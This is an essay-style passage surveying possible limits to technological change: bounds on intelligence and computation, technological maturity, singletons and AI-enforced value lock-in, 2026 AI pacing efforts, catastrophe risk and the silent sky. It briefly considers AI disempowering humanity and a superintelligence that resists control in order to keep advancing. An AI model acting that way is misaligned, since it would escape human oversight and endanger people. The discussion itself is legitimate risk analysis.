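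*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, considers Lloyd's bounds and those of Krauss and Starkman, and concludes that they are too far away to affect when highly capable AI will arrive. The brain is evidence of this distance. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it is about five times as efficient as the chips in Forethought's estimate, but still some 600,000 times less efficient than the ceiling.

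## Limits to intelligence and to what can be discovered

Physics allows computers far more powerful than any brain, but technological change could end long before anyone built them. Minds might reach a point where they can't improve any further, or they might run out of useful things to discover. Either could happen without the other, so minds that could no longer improve might still have endless discoveries to make.

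### The best possible mind

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with nearly everything Chalmers wrote about the singularity but thinks Chalmers avoided saying what intelligence is. Hutter uses a definition that he had worked out with Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score:

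Υ = Σ 2^(−K) V

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, from a simple game to a whole world. V is the reward an agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The total, Υ (upsilon), lies between 0 and 1.

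The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter had described earlier. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that could have produced what it has observed, giving more weight to shorter ones. It then chooses the action that brings the most reward on average across all of them. Because there are infinitely many programs, real machines can only approximate AIXI.

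An intelligence explosion may be possible even if intelligence has a maximum. It would be impossible in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because perfect play is easy to learn and a faster player can't improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a machine that could do this for chess, but probably not for Go. Players of these games could keep getting better without ever reaching perfect play.

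How far a superintelligence could surpass people depends on how close people already are to the maximum possible intelligence. Hutter sees no good reason to think that humans are near it, though he can't rule it out. He adds that tiny differences near the maximum might still decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race.

The theory establishes that intelligence, on this definition, has a maximum, but the score is little help in finding out how close people are to it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the score depends heavily on the programming language used to measure K, and that a suitable choice of language can make almost any agent look nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

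### Faster minds and better minds

Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. If a mind and everything around it speed up by the same factor, nothing changes for the mind. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions. If only its surroundings speed up, it has more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter expects both benefits to reach a limit, because there is only so much a mind can do with limited information or limited computing power.

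He then imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world, on computers that they keep improving. If computing speed doubles every two years of their own time, all the doublings fit into four years by clocks outside the simulation, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model. For the minds inside, though, the first 20 doublings take 40 years.

If their whole world speeds up together, these minds experience ordinary progress and notice only that the universe outside is slowing down. People outside can record what happens and replay it in slow motion for a while, but they keep falling further behind. Eventually they can't recognize what they see as intelligent activity, because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody inside or outside experiences one.

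The answer matters less for technology than it might seem, because the outside world would still receive better computers and machines at an increasing rate. But the thought experiment shows that whether change is runaway depends on whose clock measures it, since change that is steady for those living through it can be explosive for everyone else.

Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and the later estimates of returns to software research do not settle whether he is right.

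### What no mind can do

Even an ideal reasoner could not solve some problems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

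Walsh points out that no increase in performance will make an undecidable problem solvable. But a proof of undecidability rules out only a method that always works, so a superintelligence might still settle many individual cases.

Other problems are solvable in principle but become difficult so quickly as they get larger that faster computers barely help. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every setting of a row of switches, each doubling of computing power allows one more switch. Even the 106 doublings that Forethought thinks the Sun's energy might allow would add only 106 switches. Walsh concedes that shortcuts often work well in practice, but he expects even the best shortcuts to give poor answers to some problems.

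Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. But controlling a chaotic or unstable system can be much easier than predicting it. Some fighter planes are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, but a computer keeps them steady by correcting small errors many times a second, without having to predict where they would otherwise have gone.

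Perfect play also can't save a player whose position is already lost. In one version of the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of two piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the piles start out equal, the second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile. A superintelligence that had to move first would lose to a child who knew this trick. (It might persuade the child to go first.)

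None of these limits is a reason to expect technological change to stop soon. They rule out omniscience and certain victory, and technology has advanced a long way without either.

### Stalling before the top

Ord criticizes discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence. He lists several earlier points where it might stop, shown here from nearest to most distant.

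| Ceiling | Why growth might stall there |
|---|---|
| The starting AI | Its own limitations may prevent further progress |
| Training data | The data may lack knowledge that depends on context or that people don't put into words |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
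| Resources | A mind with one star's energy may be less intelligent than one with a galaxy's |
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything |

An AI could also become too large and complex to improve further while its design was still far from ideal. So an explosion might end without producing anything close to a perfect reasoner.

The lower ceilings are real possibilities, but most of them limit only a particular approach. Chipmakers might replace silicon, and researchers might replace neural networks, just as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. An explosion could stall at one of these ceilings because the AI wasn't good enough to find the replacement, then start again years later when someone else found it.

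### A proven floor

For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved exactly how far improvement can go. The newest example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Neural networks spend much of their computing time on it.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Since a large matrix can be split into a 2-by-2 arrangement of smaller ones, the saving repeats at every level, and the total falls to about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers hoped it would be exactly 2, and Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced opinions about this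 to "a sense of how the world should be".

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with the exponent formalized in Lean, that it is exactly 9/4. The table shows roughly what each exponent means for multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

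| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| What many had hoped for | 2 | 10^12 |

By this measure, mathematicians and machines have cut the work about 32,000-fold since the 1960s. They cannot make the further 32-fold cut that an exponent of 2 would have brought.

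The November proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such algorithm exists.

A proof that the exponent can't be lowered is quite different from evidence that progress has slowed. For decades the best known exponent hardly moved from about 2.37, but this was a limit of people's methods. The October method also had a limit. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves the 9/4 bound in another way and shows that its ingredients can't give a better one, but that left open whether a new idea could. The November proof covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so no future intelligence will lower the exponent.

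Even so, the result restricts technology less than one might expect. Maier notes that it concerns the number of arithmetic operations, not running time, so better chips could still multiply matrices faster. A superintelligence can also often avoid a step it can't improve. For example, it might redesign programs that now rely on matrix multiplication so that they no longer need it.

Sorting is a more familiar case. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Von Neumann, whose remark gave the singularity its name, devised merge sort in 1945, before anyone had built a stored-program computer. Merge sort needs at most about 19 million comparisons, which is within 3 percent of the minimum.

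Some problems have no best method. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for certain problems, any program that solves them can be replaced by another that is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and so on without end. Blum constructed these problems specially, and they have no known practical use, so they are weak evidence about technology. But they do show that no one can prove from the theory of algorithms alone that all improvement must end.

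### When every useful capability exists

Even if minds could improve forever, there might be a limit to what they could invent. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless research effectively ceases, people or their successors will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that the path research takes matters little in the end. If researchers neglect a technology for centuries, general progress may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

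Bostrom calls the result technological maturity, a condition in which a civilization has nearly every important capability that physics allows. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" of this kind, where no practical purpose requires human effort.

He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even unlimited effort would never produce it. Or researchers might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even if other research continued.

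Bostrom doesn't think a large number of difficult steps would block a technology forever, because each step would only take time. A permanent block would require a difficulty that nobody could divide up, such as building an enormously complex system that tolerated no errors and couldn't be built by trial and error or from separately tested parts. The 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis tolerate no errors either, but a computer can check them step by step. It is hard to say whether any important technology lacks such a shortcut.

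The conjecture supports both sides of the debate about stopping. If it is true, technological change will continue until nothing important is left to add, and then end, unless research stops first. The conjecture gives no date for this. It also depends on what counts as "important" and "basic", since a civilization that could cure every disease might still make small improvements to its furniture.

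A post on steve.blog (2024) rejects the idea of a solved world, arguing that every idea recombines earlier ones, so the number of possible ideas grows without limit. The number of combinations is enormous, as is the number of possible one-megabyte texts, but that is no reason to think that the useful ones never run out.

Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. This applies to a civilization with a finite memory, however clever it is, so it must eventually run out of novelty. But the limit is extremely remote, since a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument doesn't establish whether novelty will run out within any period that matters.

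### Whether science runs out

Vinge compared a future in which machines stop improving with the one the biologist Gunther Stent forecast in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent argued that many sciences have a bounded subject. Geographers could finish mapping the continents, and he thought biologists would similarly finish explaining heredity. Physics might have no such boundary, but he expected its experiments to become too expensive and its results too remote from human life. He also expected prosperity to weaken people's desire to achieve.

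The journalist John Horgan took up the argument in *The End of Science* (1996). His main premise was that the great theories, such as evolution, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang, are essentially true, so later scientists will add to them without overturning them. He also thought that experiments cannot settle the deepest remaining questions, which leaves theorists with untestable speculation. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or another unified theory of nature's forces by 2020, and Horgan won.

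The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that every theory contains mistakes and that each successful explanation reveals new problems. He also holds that anything the laws of physics don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge, and that no law limits how much people can explain. On this view, science will always be near its beginning.

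Much of what Stent and Horgan say is about people. A superintelligence could run cheaper experiments, understand theories that no human can, and keep working when prosperous people would rather not. But Horgan also claims that the basic laws are few and that scientists already know many of them, which, if true, would limit a superintelligence too. A similar claim has been wrong before. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the great principles of physics were firmly established, and within 11 years physicists had discovered radioactivity, the electron, the first quantum effects and relativity. But Michelson's mistake shows only that people are bad at judging when a subject is complete. Discoveries can still run out, as they did for explorers, who found no more continents after Antarctica.

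Deutsch's premises are also less secure than they sound. Even if theories always contain mistakes, some of those mistakes may not matter, and new problems might keep appearing but become steadily less important.

Even a complete list of physical laws wouldn't end discovery, though. The rules of John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, fit into a few sentences. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. Yet enthusiasts didn't show until 2023 that, for any number of steps, the game contains a pattern that repeats after exactly that many. No general method can exist for determining whether a given pattern will eventually die out. So Horgan could be right about the laws of nature, and people could still keep discovering what those laws allow.

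Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. If anything physically possible is achievable with enough knowledge, a civilization that keeps learning should eventually obtain every capability on Bostrom's list. They can both be right if people keep finding new explanations after those explanations have stopped producing new capabilities. The discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, confirmed a central part of particle physics, but nobody has yet built a technology that uses the particle.

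### Change after technology is complete

The case for endless discovery is strongest in mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements cannot be proved from it. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others. This limit on proof also means that minds will never finish mathematics. The remaining theorems may not be interesting, however, and a civilization with finite memory could write down only a finite number of proofs.

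Art is harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* reports that Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. He suggests that people could change what they find interesting and learn to appreciate ever finer differences. He compares life after growth has ended to a "living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed bounds. He adds that a cup of tea may be just as enjoyable on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

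Changes like these could continue as long as anyone was alive to enjoy them, but they wouldn't normally be runaway change, because a new style of music doesn't make composers faster. Mathematical progress can speed itself up today because some theorems lead to better algorithms and computers. At technological maturity there would be no better computers to build, so a civilization with fixed resources could check only a limited number of proof steps each second. It might discover theorems forever at a steady pace, or at a falling one if the interesting theorems got harder to find.

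Its mathematicians might also find a much better algorithm, which would show that its technology wasn't complete. Ruling this out would be hard, because no general method can tell whether a program is as efficient as possible. A long plateau could therefore end with another burst of progress, but only if the remaining possible improvements were large enough to matter.

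## Change ended by choice or by catastrophe

Even with plenty left to discover, technological change could stop because those able to continue it decide not to, or don't survive.

### A single authority

A decision to stop is easiest to keep when nobody else can overturn it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would qualify. Even a moral code might qualify, if its followers favored one another so strongly that ignoring it would put anyone at a serious disadvantage. A singleton could enforce a few background rules without managing people's daily lives.

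One of those rules might limit technology. A singleton could forbid self-improving machines while allowing new medicines, or it could freeze all technology at a level that suited its goals. Bostrom notes that if a single country tried this today, other states might overtake it or invade, its people might emigrate, and foreign inventions would leak in. A singleton has no neighbors, so no outside pressure would force it to lift the limits. To remain a singleton, though, it would also have to control space travel, since Bostrom doesn't count a world government as one if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth.

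Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunters to nation states and international alliances. The trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Superintelligence gives a better reason to expect a singleton, because a group with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up.

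### Keeping an institution the same for a million years

No government has stayed the same for even a few thousand years. Rulers die, their successors disagree about what the founders meant, and officials pursue their own aims. In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would remove these causes of change. Software doesn't age, and digital minds can be copied exactly.

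Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarizes how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution forever. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. It would then put that AI in charge of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the AI in many places. The enforcing AIs would learn and might drift from their original goals, so the power would periodically reload the original AI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court has to interpret the American Constitution.

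Storing the copies is the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost in any year, and the survivors replace lost copies every January. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. With five copies, the chance of losing all five in a given year is one in ten billion if the losses are independent. But a war or a shared software flaw could destroy every copy at once. If the yearly chance of that were one in a million, the institution would last about a million years on average, however many copies it kept.

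Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that its builders know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution at the start.

The institution could start with only some of this security and build up the rest over time. A government that could count on 10 years in power might use them to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

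Hanson doubts that immortality keeps values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots". Checking a mind against a stored original partly answers this objection, since no firm can consult an exact copy of its founder. But an original that woke after a million years would know nothing about the world it had to judge, and the learning it needed to do first might change its values.

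A regime could reduce this problem by stopping technological change, which would make its constitution easier to apply. Lock-in therefore gives rulers some reason to want a halt. But a constitution could also require endless research, and enforcing it would then keep technology changing.

Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to the word "forever", though a billion-year halt would be permanent for most purposes. Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in, which he lists among the argument's weakest points in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

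### What a superintelligence would want with more technology

A regime that wants stability can forbid disruptive inventions, or make all of them itself until none are left. MacAskill notes that reaching this end point, technological maturity, would end upheavals from new technology. Reaching maturity first is probably safer for the regime, because one that froze its technology early could still lose to a secret inventor or to visitors from another star.

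Better technology would help a superintelligence achieve almost any large-scale goal, whether it values happy people or the park benches of Bostrom's track hypothesis. The superintelligence would have to decide how long to keep improving its tools before using them.

Suppose its resources will last T years whether it uses them or not, as a star's light does, and that it does research for the first t years and pursues its goal for the rest. If E(t) is how much it achieves per year with the technology it has by then, the total is

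E(t) × (T − t)

This total rises with more research as long as E grows each year by a fraction larger than 1/(T − t). If T is ten billion years, roughly the lifetime of a star like the Sun, research is worth continuing until it improves results by less than about one part in ten billion a year. A thousand years of research that raised efficiency by 1 percent would use a ten-millionth of the available time, so the gain would be 100,000 times the loss.

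A patient machine would therefore do nearly all the useful research first, then change its technology very little for billions of years. If it could do research and pursue its goal at the same time, it would have even less reason to stop researching early, though it would still run out of things to discover.

An impatient machine might leave a great deal undiscovered. If it valued results 5 percent less for every year it had to wait, it would stop putting research first once its technology was improving by less than about 5 percent a year. A machine with a small goal, such as keeping one museum safe, would need much less technology, though it might still want enough to defeat anyone who threatened the museum. A machine that already had most of what it wanted might also refuse an experiment with even a tiny chance of destroying everything.

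So a superintelligence with no rivals would probably stop eventually, but most goals give it reasons not to stop soon.

### Rivals

If there are several powers, each has to consider what the others will do. Japan's rulers severely restricted contact with the outside world from the 1630s, and for two centuries this did them little military harm. In 1853 American steam warships arrived in Edo Bay, and Japan had no fleet that could resist them. Within a few decades it had railways, a modern navy and a constitution.

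Stopping puts a power at a greater disadvantage when technology is changing fast. If a power stands still for ten years while a rival's technology improves by 2 percent a year, the rival's technology ends up 22 percent better. If the rival's technology doubles every year, it ends up about a thousand times better. Competitive pressure against a halt is therefore strongest during runaway change, which is also when people would have the strongest reasons to want one.

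A treaty could remove this pressure if each side could see that the others were keeping it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspection, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. MacAskill suggests that AI could make treaties more reliable. Two powers could build all their military and police AIs to obey an agreement. Each could check the other's AIs if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its inner workings, which they can't yet do reliably.

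Rivals might also leave one another alone because attacking is too hard. MacAskill thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. A society in such a system could give up research without fear of conquest. He admits that no past advantage for defenders has lasted, since attackers eventually found a way around castles and trenches. But once technology is complete, attackers will have no new weapons left to invent.

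Competition is a good reason to expect change to continue as long as there are useful things left to discover and several powers able to discover them. But competition can't produce inventions that physics doesn't allow, and it ends if one power wins.

### Slowing down before superintelligence

AI companies are already trying to slow down while competing with one another. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international efforts to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It warned that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

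At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

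The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines the paper's figures with Lifland's, for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

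| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But a waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay, because it lengthens every cycle of self-improvement. If it applied to every new model, it would set a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, that would rule out a mathematical singularity, though growth could still be extremely fast.

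Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

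These are attempts to slow development before superintelligence exists, and stopping afterwards is a different case. The companies are close rivals, and none can check very well what the others are doing. A singleton would have no rivals to fear, and its superintelligent inspectors might be hard to deceive. However, people might find a superintelligence that preferred to continue far harder to control than any company. Failing to pause in 2026 would therefore be little evidence of whether a superintelligence could stop, but it might affect whether one power or several have superintelligence when it arrives.

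### When a catastrophe is a stop

A catastrophe ends technological change only if it kills everyone who could continue it, or if the survivors never recover. European builders forgot how to make Roman concrete after the empire fell, but people eventually made concrete again and used it for much taller buildings.

Even human extinction might not end technological change. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a technological civilization while Earth remained habitable. That is a guess about something that has happened only once, and the gap between the two civilizations could last hundreds of millions of years.

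Runaway change could make catastrophe more likely by leaving people less time to think. Forethought imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster while people still think at their usual speed. There would have been more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

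Even a very small risk becomes serious if enough inventions carry it. Suppose each new technology has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization, and that these chances are independent. The probability of surviving n technologies is

0.999^n

This is 90 percent after 100 technologies, 37 percent after 1,000 and 0.005 percent after 10,000. If the pace of technological change doubled every year, a civilization could go from 100 technologies to 10,000 in less than a decade.

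The risk need not stay the same, of course. If the chances are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and all of them are small, the probability of surviving is approximately

e^−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

A civilization has some chance of surviving an endless series of inventions only if the risks of each one add up to a finite total. Here are four ways the risk per invention might change, each starting at 0.1 percent.

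| Risk from each new technology | Survival after 1,000 | After 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls by a thousandth each time | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by a hundredth each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1%, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of that, and so on | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |

The risks in the last row follow Yampolskiy's harmonic series, which has no finite total, so disaster is certain eventually. But the chance of survival wouldn't fall to 50 percent until after about 10^301 technologies. For any period that matters, this civilization is safer than the ones in the second and third rows, even though those might survive forever. The total risk over that period matters more than whether the series has a finite total.

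If technology reaches maturity, the number of new inventions is finite and so is the total risk from them. An end to technological change could therefore make long-run survival possible. If change never ends, survival requires new inventions to become safer fast enough to offset their growing number.

Stopping technological change has risks too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes the risk of taking a step, such as building a new machine, from the risk of remaining in a dangerous state, such as a nuclear standoff. A civilization that stopped inventing but still faced a 0.1 percent yearly risk of nuclear destruction would have about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. A halt could also leave people without new technology that reduces existing risks. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it, which suggests that people could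 deflect some asteroids heading for Earth.

### The urn and the time of perils

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People haven't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck. Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a metal object between sheets of glass. Before physicists worked out the details, they couldn't have known this was impossible.

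His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing terrible things, no global authority can solve the most serious problems between states, and at least a few people would use a terrible weapon if they had one.

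Bostrom thinks that halting technological development altogether is hardly realistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a disaster because of everything people would lose. The alternative he explores is extremely effective policing combined with effective global governance, which together come close to a singleton. A world that protects itself from catastrophic technologies this way gains the power to stop technological development at will. It also risks a terrible government that nobody can remove, since, as Bostrom writes in his essay on singletons, "All the eggs are in one basket."

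Other writers expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for a period in which a civilization has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. On this view, if people survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there, so the total risk over time could be small.

Thorstad examined this idea in "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils" (2022). He begins with a result that surprises many people who work on reducing these risks. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and that each century people survive has the same value, v. Anyone who survives the present century can expect a future worth v/r. If we could remove a fraction f of this century's risk, we would raise the chance of surviving it by fr, and the gain would be

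fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one extra century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 0.2 percent, because later centuries would still be dangerous. People who think both that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also assume that the risk will soon fall sharply.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, and it might take too long. Economic growth could make people willing to spend more on safety, but he objects that the model behind this argument ties risk to the growth of consumption, while the worst risks seem to come from particular technologies. He also sees little evidence that people are becoming wise enough quickly enough.

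These objections show that people who believe in a time of perils have more to prove than they often admit, but they don't show that risk will stay high. If the danger comes mainly from new inventions, it will fall when inventions run out, even if nobody becomes any wiser. A superintelligent singleton might also end the danger much earlier by preventing anyone from using the worst weapons. Thorstad has reason to resist that suggestion, since he doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, which is the most likely way to produce such a singleton.

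### The silent sky

If technological civilizations usually kept advancing, one might expect to see signs of them. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and about 100,000 light-years across, so even a slow expansion could have filled it many times over. Astronomers have searched about 100,000 other galaxies for the waste heat of a civilization using most of the starlight, and in 2015 they reported that none appeared to give off more than 85 percent of its starlight as heat.

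Perhaps civilizations destroy themselves before they spread. This would fit the constant 0.1 percent risk rather well, but the catastrophe would have to leave nothing behind that could spread in their place. AI takeover is a poor explanation because the machines would probably be at least as visible as their makers.

Civilizations might also choose to stay quiet, either because they fear being noticed or because they have little use for more stars. This could explain the silence only if almost every civilization, and almost every group within each one, made the same choice, since one group that expanded could fill a galaxy. Singletons would make this more plausible, because each could prevent its own people from leaving, but nearly every civilization would still need a singleton that did so.

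There may also be no other civilization near enough for us to see. Little is known about how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, and the chance could be close to 100 percent or extremely small. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, accounts for this uncertainty and for the lack of any detected signs of other civilizations. It puts the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 percent.

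How much we can learn about technology from the silent sky depends largely on how likely it is that no other civilizations arose nearby. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories. In the first, technological change always stops before a civilization can spread. In the second, it often continues, so if other civilizations had arisen nearby, there would be only a 10 percent chance of a silent sky. If there was a 90 percent chance that none had arisen, the silence raises the probability of the first theory from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. If there was a 10 percent chance that none had arisen, the silence raises it to about 84 percent.

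Even if we saw alien civilizations across the sky, we wouldn't know whether their technology was still changing. A civilization could stop inventing at technological maturity and then spread for billions of years with the same machines. Another could stay on one planet and keep making discoveries that nobody outside would see.
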